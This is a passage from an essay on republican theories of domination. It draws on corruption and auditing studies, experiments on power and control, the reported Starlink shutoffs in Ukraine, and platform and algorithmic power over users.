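Some of the best evidence on elections comes from Brazil. In 2003 its federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by public lottery had spent federal money. Mayors may serve only two terms in a row, so only first-term mayors can seek immediate re-election. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), the economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared the two groups using the audit reports and found that mayors who could seek re-election misappropriated 27% fewer resources than those who could not.

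The lottery determined which towns were audited, but not which mayors were in their second term. Second-term mayors had already won twice and had had longer to learn where the money was. So Ferraz and Finan also compared them with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, and still found less corruption in the first term. If voters mostly succeed in removing corrupt mayors, those who reach a second term should be more honest. They misused more money anyway, which suggests that losing the prospect of re-election mattered more than any gain in honesty from voters' choices. The difference was larger where courts were less likely to punish corruption, so elections seem to have reduced corruption most where other checks were weak.

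Voters need information to choose well, and they often get it from the people who do the checking. In an earlier paper, *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan found that corrupt mayors lost more support in the 2004 municipal elections when audit findings were released before the vote rather than after it, especially in towns with a local radio station. Without the auditors, many of these voters would have had no good way to tell the corrupt mayors from the honest ones.

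American evidence is more mixed. Meirowitz cites research by Timothy Besley and Anne Case, who found that governors barred by term limits from running again tended to shirk in fiscal policy. But many states changed their term limits during the period such studies cover, which makes the comparison between governors less reliable.

A later study, *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior*, compared how the same state legislators behaved when they could run again and when they couldn't. In their last permitted term they sponsored fewer bills, did less committee work and missed more votes, but their ideological positions hardly changed. This is consistent with each of the two models explaining a different part of legislators' behaviour. The prospect of an election seems to make them work harder, while the positions they take depend more on whom the voters chose.

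The most direct test of monitoring comes from Indonesia. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 villages that were building roads with public money. He told a random selection of them that government auditors would definitely inspect their project, up from the usual chance of about 4%. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and Olken compared these estimates with the villages' accounts to find out how much money was missing. Guaranteeing an audit cut the missing share of spending by about eight percentage points.

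In other villages, Olken invited more people to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. This had little effect on average. It reduced missing wages, which villagers notice, but not missing materials, such as gravel under a road, which they can't easily check.

The audits did not make the officials honest. A good deal of money still went missing, and relatives of the people running the project got more jobs in audited villages than in unaudited ones. Some officials seem to have switched from favouritism that auditors could detect to a kind that auditors were less likely to punish. The experiment tested an announced audit of a single project, so it could not show whether the effect would last once villages grew used to the auditors.

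Ferraz and Finan returned to that problem with Eric Avis in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), using Brazilian towns that the lottery had chosen for audit more than once. A past audit reduced later corruption by about 8%. They attributed most of the reduction to officials' fear of legal and other consequences outside elections, rather than to voters replacing bad mayors with better ones.

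All of these studies measure misuse of power, not domination. Olken counted missing money, and the legislative study counted bills and votes. A mayor who could steal with impunity but never does would look as good in these data as one whom auditors and courts hold in check. The evidence therefore supports the practical claim, but it doesn't show that people governed by an honest, unchecked mayor are unfree.

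### Whether power changes the people who hold it

Electing honest people doesn't work if they stop being honest in office. Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder and colleagues (2015) tested a small version of this in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*. They had leaders divide money between themselves and their followers, similar to what economists call a dictator game. A leader could choose a division that benefited the whole group, or one that gave the leader more but reduced the total. The researchers varied the leader's power by changing the number of followers and the range of options.

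In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders with more followers misused their power more, and so did leaders with more discretion. Part of this may have been because they had more to gain. Taking a little from each of three people brings in more than taking it from one, so a leader with more followers faces a bigger temptation even if his character is the same.

The second study, with 240 participants, measured leaders' honesty and then followed them over repeated decisions. Honest people made fewer selfish choices at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. Misuse was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high baseline testosterone. The honesty result is worrying for anyone who hopes to select on character, because they could have used an honesty test to find leaders who would start well, but not to predict how those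 leaders would behave later. But these were anonymous games played for modest sums, and officeholders have reputations and colleagues that players in a laboratory lack.

Character mattered more in other research. In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), Katherine DeCelles and colleagues surveyed working adults and ran an experiment in which some participants wrote about a time they had felt powerful before everyone decided how much to take from a shared pool. People who felt powerful tended to be more selfish if being moral mattered little to them, and less selfish if it mattered a great deal. The two results partly conflict. However, remembering a moment of power is different from repeatedly controlling several people's money, and neither experiment resembles holding office for ten years.

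The calculation about treasurers showed how much depends on who applies, which differs between countries. For *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked Indian students to roll a die in private and report the results, and paid them more for higher numbers. Nobody could prove that any one student had lied, but a long run of sixes strongly suggested it. Students who seemed to cheat were more likely to want government jobs. Among government nurses given the same task, those who seemed to cheat were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work, so the test predicted real misconduct to some extent.

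In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found the opposite in Denmark, where more dishonest students were less likely to want a public career. Denmark has very little corruption, and public jobs appeal less to dishonest people when they offer few opportunities to steal. Effective checks may therefore improve selection by discouraging dishonest people from seeking office. If a country dropped its checks because its officials were honest, it might gradually attract less honest ones.

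### When control drives out goodwill

Checks can also make good people worse. Mansbridge cites a 1971 experiment by the psychologist Edward Deci, in which people solved three-dimensional puzzles in three sessions. One group earned money for each puzzle, but only in the second session. In the third, the experimenter left the room, and that group did fewer puzzles than the people who had never earned money. Psychologists call this crowding out, because an outside reward displaces a person's own reasons for doing something. Mansbridge expects a similar loss of motivation in a civil servant who likes her work and then has to report every step to a superior.

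Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested the effect of control in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give any number of them to another, the principal, who received double the amount given. The principal could impose a minimum or leave the agent free. A minimum should help the principal if the agent is selfish, since he would otherwise give nothing. But when the minimum was 10 points, agents gave an average of about 17.5 points if the principal imposed it and about 23 if she left them free. Most agents gave less under control, and this loss outweighed the extra points gained from the selfish ones.

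The harm seems to have come largely from the distrust that control implied. Agents did not react this way when the experimenters set the minimum, presumably because it then expressed no distrust on the principal's part. A rule that applies to everyone in an office may therefore do less harm than an inspection that a manager orders for one employee. The size of the minimum also mattered. At 20 points, the difference between trusted and controlled agents almost disappeared, because the minimum itself guaranteed so much.

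Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment four times in *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012). They largely confirmed that some people respond to control by giving less, but in most of their repetitions the loss was too small to cancel the benefit of imposing a minimum. Falk and Kosfeld's original result therefore probably overstates how often control backfires.

These experiments are easy to reconcile with Olken's road study, because control can destroy only goodwill that already exists. In the Indonesian villages a large share of the money was disappearing, so the audits could prevent a lot of theft while undermining relatively little honesty. Mansbridge makes the same qualification, claiming only that tight control harms the work of people who are already motivated to do it well.

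A different hidden drawback of elections is that they reward officials for looking good to voters. In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole use a simple model to show that accountability lets the public screen and discipline officials but may also lead officials to pander to public opinion and neglect the welfare of minorities. Some decisions may therefore be safer with a judge who does not face re-election.

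Pandering also makes character harder to see. A biased politician who wants a second term has a strong reason to act like a public-spirited one in his first. Smart and Sturm (2013) argue that a two-term limit can help voters by making a second term worth less. A politician who knows that his second term would be his last has less to gain from pretending, so he acts more truthfully in his first, and voters can more easily identify and remove those who don't share their preferences. The argument doesn't support abolishing elections, since voters need them to do this.

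Mansbridge has similar doubts about transparency. She argues that, beyond a necessary minimum, it takes up officials' time with paperwork and makes negotiation harder, because people who bargain in public tend to posture. She prefers the US Supreme Court's practice of deliberating in secret but publishing the facts and reasons behind its decisions. This reduces monitoring while preserving the duty to give reasons, which is one component of accountability. It works only if the published reasons are the real ones, which is harder to establish when no outsider saw the discussion.

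Pettit took the danger of crowding out seriously in *Republicanism*. He objected to regulation designed around the worst people, because heavy penalties and constant suspicion can teach everyone else to think like knaves. He recommended designing it first for people inclined to comply. Institutions should first screen, by choosing suitable people for a job and limiting their options. Sanctions should come next and support the reasons decent people already have, for example through their colleagues' good or bad opinion. Harsher penalties should be available for the occasional knave. A hospital following this plan would recruit nurses carefully, let them review one another's work and call the police only for the rare nurse who harms a patient.

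This plan is consistent with his view that a power holder's goodwill does not remove domination, because the harsh penalties remain in place for the good nurse even if she never thinks of them. But it limits how far a republican can follow Hume. It may be wise to assume everyone is a knave when deciding whether to have a check at all, but foolish to let that assumption determine how the check treats people from day to day.

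### The character of those who enforce the checks

Good character can replace some checking, but selection works best when some monitoring remains to correct it. A town that has chosen its treasurer well can audit her every third year instead of every month, and will probably get better work from her. If it stops auditing her altogether, it loses its way of finding out whether it chose badly or she has changed. The Brazilian voters needed auditors to see which mayors were corrupt, and Bendahan's honest leaders would have passed a screening test before the game began.

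Checks would still be useful even if every official had good intentions. Mansbridge imagines a world of perfectly public-spirited representatives and civil servants. They would still make mistakes because they lack local knowledge, and the people they served would leave everything to them and lose the ability to manage their own affairs. She wants hearings, citizens' assemblies and other ways for people to question officials, but chiefly so that the two sides can learn from each other. A republican would value these more if citizens could also overrule the officials.

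Virtue is hardest to replace in the people who enforce the rules. Pettit argues in *Republicanism* that republican laws need the support of widespread habits of civility, though Simpson, who thinks freedom depends on ordinary people's civic virtue, reads him as relying on institutions alone. In Pettit's account, citizens have to notice abuses, including abuses of people unlike themselves, and be ready to complain about them. Approval and disgrace then help to enforce the law. Without such habits, people may treat the law as something to get round, and officials who break it have little to fear from their neighbours.

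Rogers's work on black American republicans casts doubt on how much external sanctions can repair. He also explains why the Roman model of slavery may have led republicans to neglect this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks their theories best fit political slavery, in which the powerful need not deny the full humanity of those beneath them. External checks can then be enough, because they enforce respect for a worth that society already acknowledges. American chattel slavery, by contrast, rested on a belief in black inferiority. Rogers and the political philosopher Christopher Lebron both stress that dominated people object to their dominators' character as well as their power.

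A defender of Pettit could reply that contempt without power is an insult rather than domination. That fits the definition, but contempt can also stop the checks from working. Mississippi had a law against murder in 1955, when two white men killed Emmett Till, a black fourteen-year-old. An all-white jury acquitted them after about an hour, and a few months later the men admitted the killing to a magazine that paid them for the story.

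## One actor in control of a technology many people use

Domination, as Pettit defines it, requires the power to interfere with people at will and with impunity, but it doesn't require authority over them. Masters, landlords and mayors get their power over people from a law or an office. A company that runs a website or a satellite network usually has no authority over its customers, who chose the service and mostly like it, but whoever controls the technology may still have the power to interfere in this way with millions of people at once.

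### A pet-photo app and a delivery platform

Suppose a programmer runs an app that draws hats on photographs of pets. He can shut it down, start charging for the hats or change how they look, and no court will stop him. He has unchecked power over the app, but his users would lose very little if he closed it, and they could quickly find another. Pettit's measure of domination depends partly on how important the affected choices are, so this case scores close to zero.

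The programmer may not be interfering when he closes the app. Pettit doesn't count rewards as interference, and someone who stops giving away a small treat has arguably only stopped rewarding people. Pettit's pharmacist does interfere by refusing to sell, but her customers badly need the medicine and can't get it elsewhere in time. So whether withdrawing a service is interference, and how much the withdrawal matters, depends partly on how important the service is and how hard it is to replace.

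When a courier gets all her work through one delivery platform, the company can remove her option of working by suspending her account. It can push her down the queue whenever she turns down an order, so that refusing costs her money. It can also tell her that a district is busy when it isn't, to get her to ride there.

The contract and the law determine whether the company can do these things at will. A company that has to give notice and reasons and then face a tribunal is like the official who could close the weaver's stall only on published grounds. If its terms let it close any account for any reason, it is more like the landowner who could order the potter off his square.

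The courier's exit cost limits how badly the company can treat her and still keep her. If moving to a rival would cost her £600 in lost earnings while she rebuilt her ratings, the company could worsen her terms by up to about £600 before she would be better off leaving. The limit for the pet-photo app is a few pence, so the programmer's freedom to do as he likes is harmless. But the threat of leaving works only against a company that wants to keep her, and the company may want her gone, perhaps because she has been organizing the other couriers.

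### The reported Starlink order of 2022

Armies can depend on a private service as heavily as the courier does. Starlink is a satellite internet network owned by SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk. In July 2025 Reuters published an investigation, reprinted by Insurance Journal (2025), into an order Musk reportedly gave during Ukraine's September 2022 counteroffensive.

Two days after Russia invaded in February 2022, Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian deputy prime minister, asked Musk on Twitter to provide Starlink service, and ten hours later Musk answered that it was active in Ukraine. By the autumn, Ukrainian soldiers used it to reach their commanders, fly surveillance drones and aim artillery. The government used it to access state data it had moved to the cloud.

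According to three people familiar with the command, Musk told a senior engineer at SpaceX's offices in California to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, a region that Ukraine was trying to retake. "We have to do this," the engineer told colleagues, one of the three said. Staff switched off at least a hundred terminals. Near the front, troops lost contact, drones stopped sending pictures and artillery units struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said the outage had kept their troops from surrounding a Russian position in the town of Beryslav. Ukraine later took both the town and the city of Kherson.

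SpaceX disputes this. A spokesperson called the reporting "inaccurate" without naming an error, and pointed to an earlier statement that Starlink was fully committed to serving Ukraine. Musk didn't respond to Reuters, but a few months earlier he had written, "We would never do such a thing." The account of the order comes from anonymous sources. Reuters could not establish its exact date or how long the outage lasted. One Ukrainian signals specialist remembered it lasting several hours, while a drone expert remembered several days.

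If the three sources are right, Musk could interfere immediately, without sending anyone to Ukraine or seizing a single terminal. He did need his engineers, who carried out the order even though it shocked some of them. Everyone who could have refused it worked for Musk, whereas a tenant whose noble takes too much can at least hope that the judges don't work for the noble.

Musk also seems to have had wide discretion. Reuters describes weeks of informal talks between him and American officials before the order, but mentions no court, regulator or ally whose permission he needed. The Pentagon did not sign an agreement to pay for Ukraine's coverage until mid-2023. During the outage, Ukrainian officials called their Pentagon contacts in a panic and got few explanations. Reuters couldn't determine whether anyone in the American government raised the matter with Musk afterwards.

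Musk's motive is uncertain but may have been good. All three sources believed he feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke a nuclear strike. Vladimir Putin had threatened one on 21 September, and some senior American officials shared the fear. If that was Musk's reason, he may have thought he was preventing a catastrophe, and it is hard to prove him wrong. He would then resemble the benevolent master more than if he had acted from greed or spite. Someone had to judge how much nuclear risk was worth running for Kherson. On this account, Musk did so alone, and neither the soldiers who lost their signal nor the people elsewhere whom a nuclear war would have killed had any say.

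A defender of Musk could answer that nobody should have to supply a war he thinks is getting out of hand. A case from the same September fits this defence better. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had shut off coverage in Crimea before a planned Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Starlink had never covered Crimea and that he had only refused a request to extend it, and Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed. Refusing to extend a service leaves people where they were, at least if they haven't come to depend on getting it, whereas cutting off troops mid-advance leaves them worse off than if they had planned to manage without it. A supplier can therefore have a right to refuse service and still have a duty to give notice before withdrawing it.

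The republican prediction about how people behave under such power fits this case well. After the outage, Reuters writes, Kyiv set about charming Musk, and in November Fedorov publicly declared his trust in the service. In August 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy gave Musk one of the country's highest honours, according to Associated Press' *Zelenskyy gives Ukraine's Order of Freedom award to Musk* (2026). Zelenskyy wanted Musk to allow the use of Starlink over Russian territory, which Musk had refused, and the agency noted how important it was for Kyiv to stay on good terms with him. Ukraine also had real reasons for gratitude. The charm followed a reported cut, so it is evidence for Carter's view as well as Pettit's, because a government that expects trouble if it offends its supplier has already lost the freedom to perform some combinations of actions.

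### The restrictions of October 2026

By 2026 Ukraine also had Starshield, a version of Starlink for governments and their armed forces, under agreements made through the United States. A contract ought to limit a supplier's discretion, but SpaceX began restricting some services on 13 October without warning, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Elon Musk ordered the Starlink restrictions that disabled Ukrainian drones*. A source told Fox News Digital, in an account repeated in Gândul's *Elon Musk acuză Ucraina că a încălcat termenii și condițiile de utilizare*, that Ukrainian units found out what had happened by calling customer support. They learned that SpaceX would restrict Starshield on anything moving at 161 km/h (100 mph) or more, although the agreements ran until May 2027.

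The rule affected defence as well as attack. According to Mint's *Russia-Ukraine war*, Zelenskyy said that civilians died because interceptors that relied on the network became less effective against Russian drones.

Nobody accepted responsibility for the restrictions. Musk wrote that the US military and ultimately the president decide any limits on Starshield. Donald Trump said he didn't know who had done it, and his defence secretary said the Pentagon had issued no such directive. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* cites people familiar with the matter who said Musk decided on the restrictions. Ukraine regained wider access after more than a week. Hallas (2026) notes in *Starshield systems unlocked in Ukraine after military restrictions* that Zelenskyy had pleaded with both SpaceX and Trump before then.

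This time an outside body tried to hold the company to account. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to Musk on 20 November that his staff had asked for a briefing several times and received no substantive response. The Vanguard USA's *Himes Says Starshield Cuts Put SpaceX Contracts in Question* (2026) quotes his warning that the affair "calls into question every contract the U.S. Government has with SpaceX". Congress can withhold money until a contractor meets its conditions, and SpaceX has billions of dollars at stake. When Himes wrote, Congress had not withheld anything, and Mollman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute*, thought it unclear whether he had the votes.

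A threat on that scale is a real external check, but Americans control it. Ukrainians can't vote for Himes, summon SpaceX's managers or cut its budget. They benefit from the check as long as Congress takes their side, much as the housemaid benefits from an inspector who acts when he feels like it. If Congress's support is dependable, this may be adequate for those republicans who accept control by people on the subordinate's side. It doesn't meet Pettit's requirement that those affected share in the control.

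### Consent, exit and new options

Ukraine did at least agree to the terms of service, and Musk relied on this in October 2026. He wrote that Ukraine's army had broken the terms of commercial Starlink by using it to guide attack drones, and that SpaceX had closed the loophole. People who accept a company's rules in return for its product seem to have little ground for complaint when the company applies them.

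But agreeing to be under a power does not give anyone control of it. A customer accepts terms that the company wrote and can usually rewrite, whereas the drinker who hands over the key to his cabinet sets the terms himself. Her consent shows that the bargain was better than her alternatives, and Ukraine's alternatives in 2022 were terrible. Musk himself says that Russia had destroyed or jammed every other means of communication in the first days of the war. Published terms can still do some good, as the nobles' code did for the tenants, provided someone other than the company decides when a customer has broken them.

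Users can also leave, but Hamilton, who applies Pettit's theory to advertising and social media, gives two reasons why this isn't enough. First, the services that gather data are now so widespread that avoiding them would mean giving up most of the internet, including what people need for work. Second, someone who closes her account still lives under the politicians other users elected and the laws those politicians passed. The first reason is true of some services but exaggerated for others, since plenty of people have given up a social network without much hardship. The second holds however easy it is to leave. Hamilton accepts that it applies equally to newspapers and television, so anyone persuaded by it should also worry about the people who control them.

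Switching from Starlink to another provider was never easy for Ukraine, which had received more than 50,000 Starlink terminals by April 2025. SpaceX then had over 7,900 satellites in orbit, while OneWeb, its most advanced competitor, had about 650. A senior Ukrainian official said of the alternatives, "It takes time, it takes money."

The best argument for the controller is that his technology lets people do things they could not do before. "We wouldn't be anywhere without Starlink," said Vadym Prystaiko, Ukraine's ambassador to Britain until 2023. On Carter's measure, an army with a satellite link that might fail is very probably freer than the same army without one. Pettit also cares about the range of choices people have, so he has to count this as a gain too.

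The benefit to users doesn't cancel the owner's power over them, and over time it tends to increase that power. An army with a good satellite link designs its drones and tactics around it and lets other skills lapse. Musk wrote of Starlink in March 2025 that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off". Ukraine developed that dependence after the service began. The benefit justified taking the terminals, but it didn't require terms that let one man switch them off. A network with a notice period and an outside arbiter for shutoffs would carry the same messages.

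### Who or what does the dominating

Musk is easy to identify as a dominator, but most people who feel powerless in front of a screen couldn't say who dominates them. Writers on digital domination disagree about where to look for the dominator.

Hamilton argues that both algorithms and the companies that develop them dominate users. In one of his examples, a man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser so that targeted advertisements won't give the surprise away on another device. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master. The comparison is weak, because interference has to be more or less intentional and no advertiser wants to spoil a proposal. His example of Victor Miller is better. Miller used ChatGPT to build a chatbot that would stand for mayor, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, cut off his access. A private company decided what sort of candidate could stand,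 and voters had no way to challenge that decision, though many people would call it sensible.

Hamilton grants that recent research has calmed some fears about social media feeds turning people into extremists, but says the power to influence users makes them unfree regardless. He needs more evidence than he gives that companies have this power. Domination requires a capacity that is ready for use, so if a feed's owner couldn't change anyone's views even by trying, the owner would have no power over those views. Studies of feeds as companies now run them don't show whether owners have this power, because they don't test what a company could do if it tried. Hamilton does cite an experiment in which researchers made Facebook users' feeds more positive or more negative, and the users' own posts shifted the same way.

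Jamie Susskind's book *The Digital Republic* (2022) is more concerned with democracy. As Hamilton describes it, Susskind's basic aim is the survival of the democratic state, and he wants algorithms to be technically sound and to meet moral standards that each community sets democratically. Hamilton objects that a community's standards may oppress some of its members. He also thinks national rules leave multinational companies too much room, and wants supranational institutions, modelled on the European Union, to settle disputes. The Starlink case supports his second point. Ukraine is a democracy, but no Ukrainian law could have made a company in California keep its satellites on. However, a supranational body would need a way to compel SpaceX, and it would have to act within hours to help an army.

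In *Digital Domination and the Promise of Radical Republicanism* (2023), Bernd Hoeksema argues that the usual search for a dominating agent misses much of the problem, and that republicans should give priority to structures, meaning the economic logic and technical infrastructure on which platforms run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now allows for this view, since its basic idea of domination covers power held by "agents or systems". Suppose a social network that depends on advertising replaces its chief executive with a kinder one. She will still need people to keep scrolling, and if she shows them less of what enrages them, she may lose revenue and then her job. Structure explains this case well but not what happened in Kherson. Nothing in the market for satellite internet required anyone to cut off a region in the middle of a battle, so it mattered a great deal who was in charge.

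Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram turn the worry round. In *Rule by Automation* (2022), which Hamilton summarizes, they argue that government by algorithm could reduce domination. An algorithm has no will, so it can't be a dominating agent. It leaves officials less discretion in applying a law. And it is free of the biases that come from a person's mood, hunger or pride. A benefits office that pays by formula has no clerk whom applicants must please. (Whether an AI system could itself hold power over people is a further question.)

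They attach the conditions that the people's representatives put the system in place, that citizens can contest its decisions, and that it does not simply transmit its creators' will. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, for example, citizens must have equal influence over the officials behind the algorithm.

The Starshield speed limit applies the same 161 km/h cut-off to every terminal, so no engineer decides case by case which drone to disconnect. Whoever sets the number has all the discretion. The rule also makes no distinction between an interceptor protecting a city and a drone on its way to an attack, whereas an official might have been persuaded to treat them differently. Automation frees users from the whims of minor officials, but they depend just as much on the person who can change the rule.

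### What scale changes

A small chance of a change of heart adds up over the years. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a network's owner turns against his users, or sells or leaves the company to someone who does. The chance of getting through one year safely is 0.99. If the years are independent, the chance of getting through twenty is 0.99 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 0.82:

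1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

So a risk that looks negligible in any one year comes to about 18% over two decades.

The risk over many years depends heavily on whether each year's risk is independent of the others. Suppose instead that one owner in a hundred will harm users in his first year and the other ninety-nine never will. The risk in the first year is again 1%, but an owner who does no harm that year never will, so the risk over twenty years is also 1%. Real owners fall somewhere between these two cases. Users can learn a lot about an owner from a long record of decent conduct, but little about his heirs.

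Kings posed the same problem, but a shared technology also lets one decision reach every user at the same moment. Suppose a thousand towns each have their own telephone exchange with a separate owner, and each owner has a 1% chance of cutting the lines in a given year. An average of ten towns will be cut off each year, usually between five and fifteen, and people in those towns can drive to the next one to make a call. If all thousand towns are instead on a single network whose owner has the same 1% chance of cutting the lines, the average is still ten a year, but no towns will be cut off in ninety-nine years out of a hundred, and all thousand will be cut off in the other.

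Each resident runs the same yearly risk of losing her line under either arrangement, so the two are equal if we count only probabilities. They differ on Carter's measure if it includes what she could still do afterwards, because with separate owners help is a short drive away. A republican has a further reason to fear the single network. Citizens who want to restrain the powerful need to know that others will join them, and in these towns they would find that out over the owner's lines.

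Scale also protects users to some extent, because an owner who cuts off a thousand towns ruins his own business and everyone will notice. But modern networks let him cut off some users and keep serving the rest. Under the reported Kherson order, SpaceX switched off at least a hundred terminals in an area picked from a map, while paying customers elsewhere stayed online.

### Whether rivals would make users safer

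The obvious remedy is to have more than one supplier. Poland pays for about half of Ukraine's Starlink terminals, but it uses other military and commercial satellite systems as well. Its foreign minister, Radoslaw Sikorski, said that in peacetime a country wants the best product at the best price, but "in wartime, you want redundancy".

Extra suppliers can lower the risk of losing service if users need only one of them, or raise it if users need all of them. In the table, each supplier has an independent 1% chance of withdrawing service in any year, and users can switch immediately.

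| Arrangement | Risk of losing service in a year | Risk over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 1% | 18% |
| Two suppliers, either of which is enough | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Two suppliers, both of which are needed | 2% | 33% |

Starshield may belong in the bottom row. It runs on SpaceX's satellites under a contract with the American government, and if either the company or the government can slow it down, Ukraine has to stay on good terms with both. A courier who needs a phone, an app store, a payment service and a delivery platform to work has to stay on good terms with four parties.

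Sikorski wants the middle row, which is hard to achieve. Users can't switch immediately if every drone needs a second antenna. Two networks may also fail together if their operators fear the same government or depend on the same launch company, which would bring the risk back towards 1%.

Where users can switch between rival suppliers, the republican gain is considerable, because neither supplier can take away users' options on its own, whatever it intends. The suppliers could still do so together, like Simpson's slaveholders. But companies that compete for the same customers are not usually what Lovett and Pettit call a capable team, and laws against cartels help keep them from becoming one.

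The philosopher Andreas Schmidt gave a reason to doubt some people's further hope that rivalry will make the powerful restrain one another directly. In his paper on gun control, *Domination without Inequality?* (2018), he imagines a Wild West where everybody is a superb shot. Whoever fires first kills, and nobody avenges or prosecutes the killing. Everyone has equal power, yet each person lives only because the others choose not to shoot. Schmidt concludes that they all dominate one another.

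MacRae (2024), in *Does domination require unequal power?*, denies that this is domination. He argues that if it were, theorists would have to give up much of what they say about domination. They could no longer describe it as mastery, subordination or a loss of equal status, because nobody in the Wild West is inferior to anyone else. They would also lose their explanation of the kindly master and the decent husband under patriarchal law, whose dependants are lower in rank. And MacRae thinks it would become harder to say that domination is always objectionable, since holding some equal and unchecked powers seems to wrong nobody. He accepts that a theorist could side with Schmidt, but says this would require a drastic revision.

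This may be less of a problem than MacRae thinks. The gunfighters have no reason to defer to one another, but they have good reason to fear one another, so they fail Pettit's eyeball test. Pettit's 2026 paper also treats subordination as a counterpart of domination that differs from it in several ways, which would let him say that the Wild West has domination without subordination. MacRae is more convincing about rank. Being at the mercy of an equal who is also at yours isn't humiliating in the way that being at the mercy of a superior is.

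On either view, equal power protects people only if they can use it in time. A threat of retaliation deters an attacker who expects his victim to survive the first shot, but Schmidt's gunfighters can't count on surviving it. Likewise, if two companies could each disable the other's network and the first strike were decisive, each would have a reason to strike early.

The companies' customers would have no weapons at all. However the dispute between Schmidt and MacRae is resolved, a courier is less powerful than either company, and a balance between the companies would not change that. If the companies did start jamming each other's signals, the customers of both would lose service.

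## When outsiders cannot see how the control is used

Soldiers who lose their satellite link during a battle know at once that something is wrong, even if they can't find out who cut it. Misuse of software is often much harder to detect. If the owner of a search engine moves a rival's products from the first page of results to the third, the first page still looks normal to shoppers, and the rival may blame its falling sales on bad luck.

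### Hidden power in republican theory

In his 1996 paper, Pettit argued that domination is normally common knowledge, meaning that everyone involved knows about it, knows that the others know, and so on. People badly want to know how far they are in someone else's power, so they look for signs, which are usually easy to find because whatever gives one person power over another tends to be conspicuous. His examples include physical strength, money, political authority, and being the only doctor or police officer in the area.

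He allowed one exception, for cases where some people can secretly manipulate others by altering their options, the results they expect or the results they actually get. Those others may never learn that anyone has power over them.

Much of the control that technology companies have falls between the ordinary case and this exception. Nearly everyone who uses a search engine knows that a company runs it and could change the results, but they don't know whether the company has interfered with the page in front of them. Pettit's exception fits a more extreme case, in which outsiders don't even know that the power exists. For example, an undisclosed program might let one engineer at a messaging company rewrite people's messages before they arrive.

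For Pettit, the engineer dominates the users even though they don't know about his power, just as an employer dominates a housemaid who doesn't know that he can cancel her free Sundays. But in his 2026 paper, Pettit adds that the power holder has to know about the power. So if the company installed the program by mistake and everyone there has forgotten it, nobody dominates the users through it. An engineer who finds it starts to dominate them once he understands what it can do.

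Cécile Laborde agrees in *Being Free Feeling Free* that even a slave who is happily unaware of his servitude is unfree. As with the maid, it is hard to say what he has lost if he neither fears nor flatters his master.

Republicans have a better answer for the messaging company's users than for the maid. If her employer cancels a Sunday, she will notice and can complain or look for another place. A user won't notice that the engineer has rewritten her messages. Her ignorance helps him act with impunity, so her lack of fear is poor evidence that she is free. Carter could accept most of this, since people are more likely to misuse a power when nobody can catch them. The argument shows that secrecy makes power more dangerous, but not quite that a secret power takes anything away if its holder will certainly never use it.

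Laborde's own theory raises a further difficulty, because it treats publicly known backing from others as part of full domination. Hardly anyone, she argues, can dominate others by personal strength alone. A slaveholder who turned cruel could expect other masters to help him and courts to leave him alone, and everyone would know this. The engineer has no such backing, since his colleagues don't know about his scheme and might report him if they found out. That makes him look more like an opportunistic mugger, who on Laborde's account does not dominate the people he might rob. But the slaveholder needs other people's cooperation because he can't watch and punish everyone himself, while the program lets the engineer rewrite a million messages without anyone's help. Sole control of a widely used program would give an ordinary person something close to the superhuman abilities of the dominators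 Laborde sets aside as fantastical.

### Constraints that nobody knows about

Constraints on power can be secret too. Lovett's 2010 standard requires everyone concerned to know the rules that limit a power. Suppose a regulator enforces a rule that the messaging company may change what users see only if two engineers approve, but the regulator and the company keep this secret. Lovett's standard implies that the company still dominates its users, because they don't know about the rule.

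Pettit's comparison of good laws to antibodies seems to imply the opposite. This is the more natural conclusion as long as the regulator does its job, because an engineer who wants to tamper with a message will fail, whatever the recipient knows.

Lovett's condition makes more sense when we ask how long the protection will last. A constraint can work for a while without being public, but the people it protects can't defend it if they don't know about it. If the regulator quietly stopped enforcing the rule, no user would object. The protection therefore depends on the goodwill of the few people who know about it, and Pettit's own robustness requirement rules out relying on goodwill.

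### How someone gets away with it

People have to know about a decision before they can demand reasons for it, or punish or remove the person who made it. A controller answers for misusing a system only if somebody notices that something has happened, traces it to him, judges that he had no right to do it, and can make him correct it or penalize him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws on the economist Yanis Varoufakis for the example of warehouse and delivery workers managed by an algorithm. The algorithm assigns their workloads, and it can cut their paid hours or dismiss them if they fall short of standards it generates itself. A worker whose week shrinks from forty hours to thirty will notice, but she may be unable to tell whether a manager changed a setting, the software raised its standard or she slowed down. She can't say who treated her unfairly, or whether anybody did,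 and she typically has nobody to complain to.

Hamilton argues that algorithms can influence what people do and think without their being conscious of it, as may happen with feeds and advertisements. He adds that technology companies change their products faster than state institutions can respond. If a regulator spends a year learning to judge one version of a feed, the company may have replaced it by then.

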